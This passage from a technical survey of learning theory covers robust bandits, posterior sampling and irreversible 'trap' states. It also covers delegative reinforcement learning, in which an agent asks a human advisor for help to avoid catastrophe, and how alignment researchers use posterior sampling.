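Suppose the forecast probability of success is 0.5. For a hypothesis that assigns a probability of exactly 0.6, a success multiplies the bettor's wealth by about 1.10 and a failure multiplies it by about 0.90. On average, the bettor breaks even if the forecast is right and gains 2% per round if the hypothesis is right. A hypothesis that allows any probability from 0.2 to 0.8 includes the forecast, so its bettor does not bet. Each bettor uses the distribution in its hypothesis's set that is closest to the forecast, which removes the ambiguity in Bayes' rule.

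If the forecast kept contradicting a true hypothesis, that hypothesis's bettor would eventually hold more than the total wealth, which is impossible. For a finite class $\mathcal H$, the total squared error relative to any true hypothesis is therefore at most $\ln(2|\mathcal H|/\delta)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 1,000 hypotheses and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is 12.2, however long the run.

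Forecasts can be accurate in this sense and still be too high. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees at least 0.7 from an arm that actually yields 0.8, and the market forecasts 0.9. The forecast satisfies the guarantee, so the hypothesis's bettor has no reason to bet against it. Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor that profits whenever rewards fall short of the forecast. This limits the total overestimate to about 470 over 10,000 rounds for $\delta = 0.01$, and the limit grows only as $\sqrt T$. The wealth shares look like a posterior, but the algorithm uses them to form a forecast, not to sample a hypothesis.

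For linear robust bandits, the new bound is of order $\kappa\,(1 + 1/s)\,Z\sqrt{WT}$ up to logarithmic factors, which improves the dependence on $Z$ from $Z^2$ to $Z$. Appel and Kosoy also study robust MDPs, in which nature chooses each transition from a set attached to the current state and action. Their bound on robust regret is of order $H\sqrt{S^3AK}$ for $S$ states, $A$ actions and $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, with the expected reward per episode scaled to at most 1. The minimax rate for an ordinary MDP whose transitions may change between steps is $\sqrt{SAHK}$ under the same scaling. The robust bound is larger by a factor of $S\sqrt H$, which is about 63 for 20 states and ten steps.

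An earlier bound for the same robust problem grew as $K^{2/3}$. The new bound grows more slowly in $K$ but depends more heavily on the number of states. If we put both on the same reward scale and ignore constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only when $K$ exceeds $S^7A$, which is 6.4 billion episodes for 20 states and 5 actions.

Appel and Kosoy also prove a lower bound. Together, the upper and lower bounds determine which classes allow regret to grow as $T$ raised to a power below 1, provided the agent can estimate the hypotheses well enough. They do not determine the exact power, and in one case the upper bound is of order $T^{3/4}$ while the lower bound is $T^{1/2}$.

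### What an agent can compute

None of these results shows that the algorithms run in reasonable time. IUCB must search the plausible hypotheses for the best guarantee, and Estimation-to-Decisions must solve a minimax problem over the whole class in every round. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the first polynomial-time algorithm for a linear case. In that case, the arms and the outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis fixes linear equations that link the arm to the average outcome.

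The agent keeps an ellipsoid that summarises the combinations of arm and average outcome it has seen. For an arm $x$ and outcome $y$, let $\pi(x,y)$ measure how far the pair lies from the centre, with the value 1 at the surface. The agent pulls the arm that maximises

$$\min_y\big[r(x,y) + \lambda\,\pi(x,y)\big].$$

The penalty $\lambda\pi$ makes the score optimistic, because a bad outcome lowers the score less when the agent has seen little evidence for that outcome. The agent keeps pulling the same arm until its average outcome $\bar y$ after $n$ pulls satisfies $n\,\pi(x,\bar y) \ge 1$, then enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again. This happens about $\ln T$ times. Each block of pulls adds regret of order $\lambda$, and each round adds about $1/\lambda$, so $\lambda = \sqrt T$ gives total regret of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms. A simpler version with fixed-length blocks has regret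 of order $T^{2/3}$. Kosoy and Pathak report that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement to $\sqrt T$ from their notes.

Any of three small changes to this case makes the problem NP-hard: replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes), allowing the arms to form a general polytope, or letting the equations include a product of the arm, the hypothesis and the outcome. After each change, finding the arm with the best guarantee is NP-hard even if the agent knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a class in which this planning step is easy but learning is still hard.

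When the agent in a robust MDP cannot observe nature's choices, it remains open whether any polynomial-time algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt K$ with polynomial dependence on states, actions and episode length. The bound for robust MDPs relies on episodes that restart, so that a bad choice in one episode cannot reduce the reward available in the next.

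## Irreversible mistakes: posterior sampling with an advisor

When the environment never resets, one bad action can lower the reward available for the rest of the run. A trap is a state that causes such a permanent loss. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses two environments to show why no algorithm can learn to avoid traps from experience alone. In the first, action $a$ keeps the agent in its starting state, where it earns 1 per step, and action $b$ moves it to a state where it earns 0 forever, whatever it does. The second environment swaps the two actions. Before its first action, the agent can't tell which environment it is in.

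Suppose the agent takes $a$ first with probability $q$. Over $T$ steps, its expected regret is about $(1-q)T$ in the first environment and $qT$ in the second. The larger of these is at least $T/2$, so no algorithm can have sublinear regret in both. If the two environments are equally likely under the prior, every agent, including the Bayes-optimal one, has a Bayesian regret of about $T/2$.

The information-ratio bounds worked because an agent could lose a lot of reward only while it was learning a lot. Here the first action reveals all the available information, $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. If that action was fatal, the agent loses 1 per step from then on, even though it has nothing left to learn.

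### How the usual guarantees avoid traps

Many regret bounds assume that the environment resets after each episode. With 1,000 episodes of ten steps, an agent that takes the fatal first action in Kosoy's example loses at most ten units of reward and never repeats the mistake. In a single run of 10,000 steps, it loses nearly 10,000 units. Some analyses use episodes without resetting the environment, and compare the agent in each episode with one that acts optimally from the same state. Once the agent is in a trap, even the optimal policy earns nothing from that state, so the measured regret stops growing while the reward stays at zero.

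Other bounds assume there are no traps. The original guarantee for UCRL2, for example, assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other.

Both assumptions are reasonable for a board game or a simulator. Kosoy argues that they fail for tasks like controlling a spacecraft or performing surgery, when no simulation captures enough of the real situation to train the agent in advance. She adds that algorithms designed for low regret under these assumptions eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring.

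### A gamble that posterior sampling keeps offering itself

In Kosoy's pair, all algorithms do equally badly on average. In other problems with traps, posterior sampling does much worse than necessary. Suppose action $a$ is safe, yields a reward of 0.9 per step and gives the agent no information. Action $b$ is fatal with probability 0.99 and otherwise yields 1 per step. Compared with $a$, taking $b$ loses 0.9 per step with probability 0.99 and gains 0.1 per step with probability 0.01, so the Bayes-optimal agent never takes it, however long the horizon.

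Posterior sampling takes $b$ as soon as it draws the hypothesis in which $b$ is safe, which happens with probability 0.01 per draw. Taking $a$ gives the agent no information, so this probability never falls. After 100 draws the agent has taken $b$ with probability $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$. If it follows each draw for 100 steps, its Bayesian regret over the 10,000 steps is about 3,300, compared with 10 for the Bayes-optimal agent.

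An optimality theorem for Thompson sampling does not rule this out. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) allows any countable class of environments, with or without traps. The agent draws an environment, follows its optimal policy for long enough to cover most of the discounted future, and draws again. The paper proves that the expected gap between the best achievable value and the agent's value goes to zero in every environment in the class. But both values are measured from the agent's current situation. In a trap all actions are equally bad, so every action is optimal and the gap is zero.

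In the example, the theorem rules out sticking to $a$ forever when $b$ is safe, which is what the Bayes-optimal agent does. It still allows an agent to take $b$ when $b$ is fatal, and with unlimited draws Thompson sampling does so with probability 1. Leike and colleagues acknowledge this and add that an agent with this kind of optimality must try every trap, in case one hides a large reward.

They also prove that regret is sublinear, though without a rate, if the environment is recoverable. An environment is recoverable if an agent could follow the worst policy for a long time, switch to the optimal one, and still get most of the remaining value. Even without traps, Thompson sampling can do much worse than the Bayes-optimal policy. In one of their bandits, a known arm pays $1-\varepsilon$, one of $n$ others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. With $n = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 100 rounds,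 staying with the known arm has a regret of 0.1, while Thompson sampling searches for the better arm and has a regret of about 50.

### An advisor who knows where the traps are

The agent needs some source of information other than trying the actions itself. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, it can choose an action called delegation, which lets an advisor act in its place for one step. The agent then sees what the advisor did and what state followed. The advisor answers by acting in the environment, unlike in the bandit alignment problem, where the agent gave up reward to get answers about preferences.

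Kosoy discounts reward $n$ steps ahead by $\gamma^n$ and multiplies the total by $1-\gamma$, so that values and regret lie between 0 and 1. The effective horizon is then about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Let $Q(s,a,\gamma)$ be the best value the agent can still achieve after taking action $a$ in state $s$. An action is safe if it preserves the best long-run value:

$$Q^0(s,a) = \max_{a'} Q^0(s,a'), \qquad Q^0(s,a) = \lim_{\gamma\to 1} Q(s,a,\gamma).$$

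A mistake that loses ten steps' worth of reward is safe in this sense, because ten steps make no difference in the limit. In Kosoy's first environment, $Q^0$ is 1 for action $a$ and 0 for action $b$.

She calls an advisor $\varepsilon$-sane if, in every state, it takes only safe actions and takes some long-run optimal action with probability above $\varepsilon$. The second condition is weak, since with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the advisor can choose badly almost nine times in ten, as long as those choices are safe. An agent that delegated every step would therefore avoid all traps but could earn very little reward. In a bandit every action is safe, so even an advisor that picks arms at random can be sane, and an agent that always delegated to it would never improve.

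The agent has $N$ hypotheses with equal prior weight, and it knows the reward function. Each hypothesis specifies both how the environment responds and how the advisor behaves, and under each one the advisor is $\varepsilon$-sane. This lets the agent connect the advisor's behaviour to the location of traps, because any action the advisor would ever take in a state is safe there.

### The algorithm

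The algorithm is PSRL with a safety check and a rule for dropping unlikely hypotheses. It has two parameters, an interval length $T$ and a probability threshold $\eta$:

1. At the start of each interval of $T$ steps, draw a hypothesis from the current belief. Choose a policy that is optimal under it and whose action the advisor would take with probability above $\varepsilon$ in every state.
2. At each step, look up the action this policy recommends. Take it if, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor has some chance of taking it in the current state. Otherwise delegate.
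3. Update the belief by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, after a delegation, the advisor's action.
4. Give probability zero to every hypothesis that has fallen below $\eta$, and rescale the others.
5. If step 4 has eliminated the hypothesis drawn for this interval, take any action that passes the check in step 2 until the interval ends, and delegate when there is none.

In Kosoy's pair of environments, the agent delegates exactly once. Whichever hypothesis it draws, it delegates because the advisor would never take the recommended action if the other hypothesis were true. The advisor then takes the safe action, which identifies the environment without loss.

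The check also removes the gamble in the 99-to-1 example. Suppose that when $b$ is safe the advisor takes it one time in ten, and when $b$ is fatal the advisor never takes it. If the agent draws the fatal hypothesis, it takes $a$ directly, since the advisor might take $a$ under both. If it draws the other hypothesis, it wants $b$ and has to delegate. Each time the advisor responds with $a$, the odds that $b$ is safe fall by a tenth. With $\eta = 0.001$, the agent gives up on $b$ after 22 such delegations. If $b$ really is safe, the advisor reveals this in time with probability 0.90. (Kosoy's theorem is for equal prior weights, but the steps are the same for unequal ones.)

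The agent discards improbable hypotheses because otherwise a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion could keep blocking an action, and the agent might go on delegating almost indefinitely. In doing so it risks eliminating the true hypothesis, which sometimes happens and can lead it to enter a trap.

### What mutual information does in the proof

Discarding also complicates the analysis, because the agent's belief is no longer an exact posterior. Kosoy therefore analyses an imaginary setting in which a signal reveals the true hypothesis whenever its probability would fall below $\eta$. Discarding a hypothesis that falls below $\eta$ is then ordinary conditioning on the absence of that signal. The imaginary and real settings differ only if the real agent discards the true hypothesis, which happens with probability at most $\eta(N-1)$.

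Mutual information then limits the number of delegations. When the agent delegates because step 2 failed, the hypothesis it drew gives the recommended action a probability above $\varepsilon$, while some other remaining hypothesis gives it zero. Each has a probability of at least $\eta$, so the advisor's choice is evidence between them. For $\varepsilon$ below one over the number of actions, Kosoy shows that each delegation yields at least

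$$\eta\,\ln\!\big(1 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{1/\varepsilon - 1}\big)$$

nats about which hypothesis is true, a quantity of order $\eta\varepsilon$. The agent starts with $\ln N$ nats of uncertainty, so dividing $\ln N$ by this amount bounds the expected number of delegations over the whole infinite run.

Information also limits the reward that the agent loses by drawing the wrong hypothesis. Let $U$ be the average reward in an interval, $\bar u$ its expected value, and $u^*$ the expected value if the draw were always the true hypothesis. The posterior-sampling identity and Pinsker's inequality then give

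$$I \ge 2\eta\,(u^* - \bar u)^2,$$

where $I$ is the information that the draw and the interval's reward provide about the truth. The information ratio is therefore at most $1/(2\eta)$. The threshold matters here because a correct draw must have probability at least $\eta$. If it could be arbitrarily unlikely, the bound would be useless.

The remaining loss is the one that carries over from one interval to the next. Traps would make it enormous, but in the imaginary setting the agent and the advisor take only safe actions, so the agent loses only time. Each hypothesis has a fastest rate at which any state's optimal value changes with $\gamma$, for discount factors above the chosen one. Kosoy measures the loss by $\bar t$, the average of this rate over hypotheses. Roughly, $\bar t$ is the number of steps' worth of reward the agent can lose through a non-fatal mistake.

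Bayesian regret is at most a constant $C$ times the sum of four terms, where $A$ is the number of actions:

| Source of regret | Term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding the true hypothesis | $\eta N$ | 0.10 |
| Ending intervals in a worse but recoverable state | $\bar t/T$ | 0.09 |
| Drawing a wrong hypothesis | $\sqrt{(1-\gamma)\,T\ln N/\eta}$ | 0.01 |
| Delegating | $\dfrac{(1-\gamma)\,T\ln N}{\eta^2}\Big(\dfrac1\varepsilon + A\Big)$ | 0.10 |

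The example has 10 hypotheses, 5 actions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\bar t = 9$, $\eta = 0.01$, $T = 100$ and an effective horizon of 350 million steps. The last term has $\eta$ squared because the proof compares the agent with one that drew the true hypothesis. That draw may have probability only $\eta$, and delegations could be $1/\eta$ times as frequent after it.

### The theorem and its size

A smaller $\eta$ makes it safer to discard hypotheses but increases the number of delegations. A longer interval means fewer transitions between policies but makes each bad draw last longer. If $\eta$ shrinks in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ and $T$ grows in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$, all four terms are of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$. Multiplying by $N$ turns the average over hypotheses into a bound for each one:

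$$\mathrm{Reg}(\gamma) \;\le\; C\left(N^6\,\ln N\,\Big(\frac1\varepsilon + A\Big)(\bar t + 1)\right)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4}.$$

Unnormalised regret over an effective horizon of $n$ steps is of order $n^{3/4}$, and the number of delegations is of order $n^{1/4}$. A horizon 16 times as long therefore doubles the number of delegations and halves the normalised regret.

The guarantee takes a long time to become useful. For the example in the table and $C = 1$, the expression in the large brackets is about $3.5 \times 10^8$. The worst-case bound is therefore above 1, the most that any agent can lose, until the effective horizon exceeds 350 million steps, or eleven years at one step per second. Getting the bound down to 0.1 takes 10,000 times as long. The factor $N$ is responsible for much of this. At 350 million steps the four terms of the Bayesian bound add up to 0.30, and that bound first drops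 below 1 at about three million steps. (Ten times 0.30 is 3 rather than 1, because the constant in the worst-case bound has to absorb the sum of four terms.)

The limit on delegations looks better. With $\eta = 0.01$, the expected number in the imaginary setting is at most about 6,100 over a horizon of 350 million steps. In the real setting, Kosoy can only bound the probability of exceeding a given number. If the agent has discarded the true hypothesis, which can happen here with probability up to 0.09, the proof does not rule out that it delegates forever.

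The agent must also know $\gamma$ in advance, since $\eta$ and $T$ depend on it. An agent that plans further ahead uses a lower threshold and is more cautious from the start.

### From a rational advisor to a merely sane one

The idea began in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2017), which addresses a harder problem where the agent does not know the reward function either, and only the advisor observes reward. The hypotheses can be any countable set of environments with rewards, including environments that are not MDPs. Kosoy proves that if one of the hypotheses is true, an agent can get nearly all the achievable value as the horizon grows.

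This requires a much better advisor, a "soft maximiser" whose probability of taking an action falls exponentially with the long-run value the action would lose. The parameter $\beta$ sets how steeply the probability falls, and it must grow faster than $t^{2/3}$, where $t$ is the time scale of the discounting.

A commenter on the post explained where the exponent comes from. Suppose the agent delegates whenever every action has an expected loss above $\beta^{-1}t^{-1/x}$, for some $x$. Over about $t$ steps, it loses up to $\beta^{-1}t^{1-1/x}$ by acting alone. It delegates about $t^{2/x}$ times and loses about $\beta^{-1}$ each time, because the advisor is imperfect. The two losses are of the same order when $1 - 1/x = 2/x$, so $x = 3$ and both are $\beta^{-1}t^{2/3}$. If $\beta$ grows faster than $t^{2/3}$, the total goes to zero.

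Later that year, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) let the agent observe reward and restricted the environments to finite MDPs. These changes allowed a weaker assumption about the advisor, who only had to avoid traps and have some chance of taking a nearly optimal action. The regret bound rose from order $n^{2/3}$ to order $n^{3/4}$. The 2019 paper kept this rate and worked out how the bound depends on $N$, $\varepsilon$, $A$ and $\bar t$.

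Both 2017 posts also allow "corrupt" states, in which the advisor is no longer reliable, for instance because someone has manipulated it or tampered with its channel to the agent. In the later post, the advisor must never move from an uncorrupted state to a corrupt one, and some nearly optimal action must also avoid corruption. The agent can then treat corruption as another trap. Kosoy calls the requirement on the advisor unrealistic for humans. It also assumes that the advisor can avoid every catastrophe on its own. *New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the work, mentions a variant in which the agent can mitigate catastrophes that the advisor could not.

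### Objections from the forum

One commenter on the first post asked how a soft-maximising advisor could keep an agent out of traps. Such an advisor takes every action with positive probability, including the fatal ones, so an agent that delegates to it will fall into a trap with positive probability, and its regret should be linear.

Kosoy replied that the argument holds for a fixed policy but not for policies that change with the horizon $t$. If the probability $p(t)$ of entering a trap goes to zero as $t$ grows, the expected loss $p(t)\,t$ is sublinear. She gave an example with three actions, where one is fatal, one gives a reward of 0 and one gives a reward of 1. At the slowest growth rate for $\beta$, with constants of 1 and $t = 1{,}000$, the advisor is about $e^{-100}$ times as likely to take the fatal action as the best one. But it only needs to favor the action with reward 1 over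 the one with reward 0 by a factor of $e^{0.1} \approx 1.1$, so it can be nearly indifferent between those two.

The same example shows why the agent shouldn't always delegate, which the commenter asked about next. Acting alone, the advisor earns only a little over half the available reward, while the agent can see which action the advisor chooses most often and take it every time. The commenter also suspected that the agent would always prefer to ask if any risk of infinite loss remained. Kosoy pointed out that no loss is infinite in this framework, because discounted reward is bounded. The agent can therefore accept a small risk of a trap, provided the risk goes to zero as the horizon grows.

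These replies meet the logical objection, but they still rely on a very demanding assumption about people. A human advisor does not become exponentially more careful because the machine is planning further ahead. The sane advisor of the later work avoids this scaling, but it must never make a fatal mistake. If the advisor entered a trap once in every 10,000 delegations, 6,100 delegations would carry a 46% chance of disaster. The safety check would also stop working if the hypotheses described such an advisor accurately. The algorithm blocks an action only if the advisor's probability of taking it is exactly zero under some hypothesis. A soft maximiser gives every action a positive probability, so the algorithm would block nothing and the agent would never delegate.

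Michael Cohen raised a different objection to the second post. In one of its proofs, Kosoy assumes "without loss of generality" that every state is reachable from the initial one, and discards any that are not. Cohen replied that this might leave only one state, and that the result seemed to apply only to ergodic MDPs, in which the agent can always return to where it was. Kosoy did not answer in the thread.

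The objection seems mistaken. Discarding states that no sequence of actions can reach changes nothing for the agent, and the assumption does not require that the agent be able to return to the starting state. In Kosoy's first environment, the agent can reach the trap from the starting state, so the trap stays in the problem even though the agent cannot return. Cohen was right to question the nearby remark that standard regret bounds apply only to episodic settings. The 2019 paper states more accurately that most of these bounds either apply to episodic settings or assume an environment without traps.

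### Asking for help without a posterior

Kosoy's agent needs a finite list of complete hypotheses, one of which is exactly right about both the environment and the advisor. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider finite lists unrealistic for many applications and replace Bayesian inference with an assumption about similar situations.

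At each step the agent sees an input $x$, a list of $n$ numbers describing its situation, and either acts or asks a mentor. If it asks, it learns the mentor's action, which counts as its own for that step. The payoff $\mu(x,y)$ is the probability that action $y$ avoids catastrophe in that step, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of surviving the whole run. Regret is the mentor's survival probability minus the agent's. The agent never observes payoffs, because in reality we can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

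Their key assumption, local generalization, is that the mentor's action $\pi(x')$ for a similar input $x'$ is almost as safe as the mentor's action for $x$ itself:

$$\big|\mu(x,\pi(x)) - \mu(x,\pi(x'))\big| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

This allows some actions to be certainly fatal, as long as the mentor never takes them in nearby situations. But where the mentor switches from one action to another, both must be about equally safe. Some restriction of this kind is necessary. Plaut and colleagues show that if every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, no algorithm could avoid every mistake without asking the mentor too often.

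Local generalization is not enough by itself. In one counterexample, the inputs between 0 and 1 are divided into equal sections, and the safe action in each section is chosen independently. The wrong action is only slightly dangerous, but a question about one section gives no information about the others. With a million steps, 1,000 questions, 10,000 sections and $L = 1$, no single mistake has more than a 0.005% chance of causing catastrophe. But at least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, the agent guesses wrong in about half of them, and its probability of surviving the run is about 1 in 77,000. The mentor would certainly survive. In general, for any algorithm whose questions become rare, the worst-case regret goes to 1 as the horizon grows.

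The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary online learning, where mistakes are recoverable. The algorithm combines two rules:

1. Keep a weight for each policy in a finite approximation of the class. Now and then ask the mentor at random, and lower the weights of the policies that would have acted differently.
2. In the other steps, draw a policy according to the weights. If the current input is close to an earlier one for which the mentor chose the same action, take that action. Otherwise ask.

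The random draw resembles posterior sampling, but the weights are based only on disagreements with the mentor, not on a probabilistic model of the world. The first rule limits how often the agent departs from what the mentor would have done. The second limits the danger of each departure, because the mentor chose the same action in a nearby situation.

Regret falls as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions grows as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, up to logarithms and factors that depend on the problem. Over a million steps with one-dimensional inputs, these expressions are 0.01 and 100,000. With ten-dimensional inputs they are 0.52 and about 720,000, so the agent would ask in most steps and still have a weak guarantee. The rates are therefore of little use for problems with many features unless the horizon is enormous.

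| | Delegative reinforcement learning | Asking a mentor |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent knows in advance | $N$ complete hypotheses about environment and advisor | A class of possible mentor policies |
| What the helper must be like | Never enters a trap; takes an optimal action with probability above $\varepsilon$ | A fixed policy that satisfies local generalization |
| Benchmark | The optimal policy | The mentor |
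| Requests for help over $T$ steps | Order $T^{1/4}$ | Order $T^{5/6}$ in one dimension, approaching $T$ in many |
| Effect of actions on later states | Part of the model | Outside the comparison with the mentor |

The difference in benchmarks matters most when the helper is careful but unskilled. Kosoy's agent can learn to do far better than an advisor who is right one time in ten. Plaut and colleagues' agent aims to survive as often as its mentor does. If the mentor is likely to cause a catastrophe eventually, low regret does not make the agent safe, and they suggest that it may be better to avoid such applications.

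Their model also leaves out planning. It compares the agent with the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, so it does not penalize the agent for reaching a situation that the mentor would have avoided. Plaut and colleagues therefore posed the open problem of whether an algorithm can keep both its regret and its number of questions growing more slowly than $T$ in a single run of an undiscounted MDP with irreversible actions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) continues this work and again relies on local generalization. It describes an agent that performs nearly as well as its mentor and gradually stops needing help, even when some errors are irreparable.

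## Why alignment theorists use posterior sampling

Alignment proposals with quite different aims use posterior sampling. Kosoy's agent uses it to choose policies while an advisor keeps the agent out of traps. Other theorists use it for agents that have to learn about one another, or to divide control among an agent's conflicting hypotheses. The clearest reason these other theorists give is exploration. An agent that maximises expected reward may never test a false belief that keeps it away from a good action, whereas an agent that samples eventually will. The mathematics suggests further reasons, but some of them would apply equally to other algorithms.

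### What a regret bound is for

Vanessa Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) is a status report on her research programme, which aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. With such a theory, one could prove that a particular design is aligned, meaning it reliably acts on its user's values. She compares these proofs to security proofs in cryptography, which don't protect someone who uses a birthday as a password but do reduce the problem to checking the assumptions. She also argues that without a theory, we can't know from experiments how results will carry over to new domains, scales and algorithms.

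The proofs she has in mind are mostly regret bounds. If the reward measures what the user values, low regret means that the agent serves the user almost as well as an agent that knew the true environment from the start. It also limits the chance of disaster. Call an action disastrous if it lowers the total value still achievable by at least $c$. Regret is the expected sum of all such drops over the run, and no drop is negative, so

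$$\mathbb{P}(\text{disaster}) \le \frac{\text{regret}}{c}.$$

If values are scaled between 0 and 1, the regret is 0.01 and a disaster would destroy half the value, then the probability of the disaster is at most 2%. In the earlier example, the delegative agent's worst-case bound of 0.1 over 3.5 trillion steps would only limit that probability to 20%. The inequality is useful only if the theorem covers the true environment, the user behaves as the theorem requires and the reward function counts the disaster as a loss.

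Kosoy wants a stronger guarantee than good performance on average over a prior. She starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which maximises expected reward under a prior over all computable environments that favours simple ones. AIXI is Bayes-optimal by definition, but this guarantees nothing about any particular environment, and we live in only one. She also points out that evolution selected humans for gathering berries and running away from lions, yet they can write code and design rockets. She takes this as a hint that intelligent agents have some guarantee that holds beyond the average case.

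Kosoy describes three obstacles to such a guarantee: traps, false hypotheses and the password game. In the password game, an agent enters bits one at a time, gets a reward if the whole string is right and starts again if it is wrong. Kosoy would like regret to grow only polynomially with the length of the environment's description and the time it takes to move between states. Both are small in this game, but the time needed to find the password grows exponentially with its length. With 20 bits there are 1,048,576 possible passwords, so an agent that follows one sampled model per attempt makes about 524,000 wrong attempts on average.

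This is consistent with the information-ratio bound. The entropy of the password is only 13.9 nats, but the first attempt yields 0.000014 nats of information. If a failed attempt adds one unit of regret, the information ratio is about 70,000. A simple description guarantees that there is little to learn, but not that the agent can learn it with little regret. Kosoy suggests treating the password as a matter of chance rather than as something the agent ought to learn, so that failing to guess it would not count as regret.

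### Which advantages come from sampling

Posterior sampling probably appeals to alignment theorists partly because its Bayesian bounds hold for any prior, and nobody knows what a good prior over human values or real environments looks like. Kosoy cites Russo and Van Roy's entropy bound as a model for what she wants. However, the agent must still hold the right prior, and the bandit bounds do not cover traps.

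The second reason is that posterior sampling makes planning easier. Kosoy notes that with irreversible transitions, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard for a small number of deterministic hypotheses. If the environment has 20 states and the agent considers 30 deterministic hypotheses, a planner that works with one sampled model only has to consider 20 states. A Bayes-optimal planner also has to track which hypotheses have survived, so it faces up to about 21 billion combinations of state and belief. Sampling avoids this calculation, but the agent no longer weighs the risk of an action across hypotheses.

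Third, information accounting limits how often an agent has to consult a human, as in Kosoy's proof for delegative reinforcement learning. If the agent starts with 1,000 equally likely hypotheses and every consultation yields at least 0.01 nats of information about which one is true, it can expect at most 691 consultations. This argument works for any agent with a correct posterior that asks only when it expects to learn at least that much, whether or not it uses posterior sampling. Sampling matters in the other half of her proof, which bounds the reward the agent loses when it acts alone.

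### A share of control for minority hypotheses

A fourth reason is that sampling gives unlikely hypotheses some influence over what the agent does. Scott Garrabrant makes this argument in his series on geometric rationality, which *unpacking geometric rationality*, a later LessWrong post, rebuilds in smaller steps. He considers an agent that knows its reward function and cares only about the next reward. Let $\mu(h)$ be the posterior probability of hypothesis $h$, and $m(h)$ the action that is best if $h$ is true. He compares three ways of choosing a distribution $p$ over actions:

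- The "AIXI" rule maximises expected reward, $\sum_h \mu(h)\sum_a p(a)\,r_h(a)$. (The real AIXI also plans ahead and has a particular prior.)
- Plurality maximises the probability of choosing the action that a randomly drawn hypothesis favours, $\sum_h \mu(h)\,p(m(h))$.
- Thompson sampling maximises the geometric average of the same probabilities, $\exp\sum_h \mu(h)\ln p(m(h))$.

The third formula leads to the same choices as Thompson sampling, though it looks different. Let $q(a)$ be the total posterior probability of the hypotheses that favour action $a$. The exponent is then $\sum_a q(a)\ln p(a)$, which equals $-\mathrm{Ent}(q) - D(q\,\|\,p)$. The agent cannot change the entropy, so it maximizes the exponent by probability matching, which means setting $p = q$ to make the divergence zero.

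The three rules can disagree completely:

| Hypothesis | Posterior probability | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $h_2$ | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| $h_3$ | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The AIXI rule picks C, with an expected reward of 0.69. Plurality picks A, which has a 0.5 posterior probability of being the best action but an expected reward of only 0.30. Thompson sampling picks A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so its expected reward is 0.45.

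Garrabrant argues for accepting the lower reward because the agent learns. Suppose one hypothesis is almost true but wrongly predicts that a certain action will get the agent eaten by wolves. If that hypothesis has enough weight, an agent using the AIXI rule or plurality never tries the action, so it never finds out that there are no wolves.

Occasional random exploration would correct this, but if the rate is fixed, the agent never stops taking random actions. A falling rate can fail too. Suppose the agent explores on day $t$ with probability $1/t$, and the false hypothesis predicts wolves only on days that are powers of two. From day 2 onwards, there is a 29% chance that the agent never explores on any of those days, in which case the false hypothesis can keep controlling its behaviour on them. A Thompson sampler that gives the wolves a probability of 0.9 tries the action on one such day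 in ten. If the true hypothesis has positive prior probability and the best action is better by a fixed margin, the sampler's probability of acting correctly goes to 1.

This argument assumes that the agent can survive its mistakes. With real wolves, it could test the hypothesis only once.

Giving each hypothesis control in proportion to its probability also ignores how much is at stake. Garrabrant counts this as a benefit for plurality, because a hypothesis can't gain influence by predicting an enormous reward, and Thompson sampling has the same property. But a hypothesis that predicts a catastrophe gains no extra influence either. If hypotheses with 5% of the posterior probability predict that an action is fatal, and the rest predict that it is slightly better than the alternative, the agent takes it 95% of the time, because the minority can't rule an action out.

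The shares also depend on what counts as a separate hypothesis. One reader of Garrabrant's post gave the example of a suitcase with a six-digit lock, where a correct guess earns 10, a wrong guess earns 1 and passing earns 9. If each combination is a hypothesis, Thompson sampling never passes, because some guess is always best in the sampled world. It earns about 1 per turn, when passing would earn 9. If there is instead a single hypothesis under which the combination is random, the agent passes. Kosoy's proposal for the password game distinguishes chance from ignorance in the same way when defining regret. Garrabrant says that where to draw this distinction depends on context, and offers no general rule.

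### Agents that learn about one another

The most developed of these proposals concerns several agents. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob predicts Alice the same way, the simulation never ends. An agent therefore tends to leave other agents as capable as itself out of its hypotheses, so none of those hypotheses matches the true environment and realizability fails.

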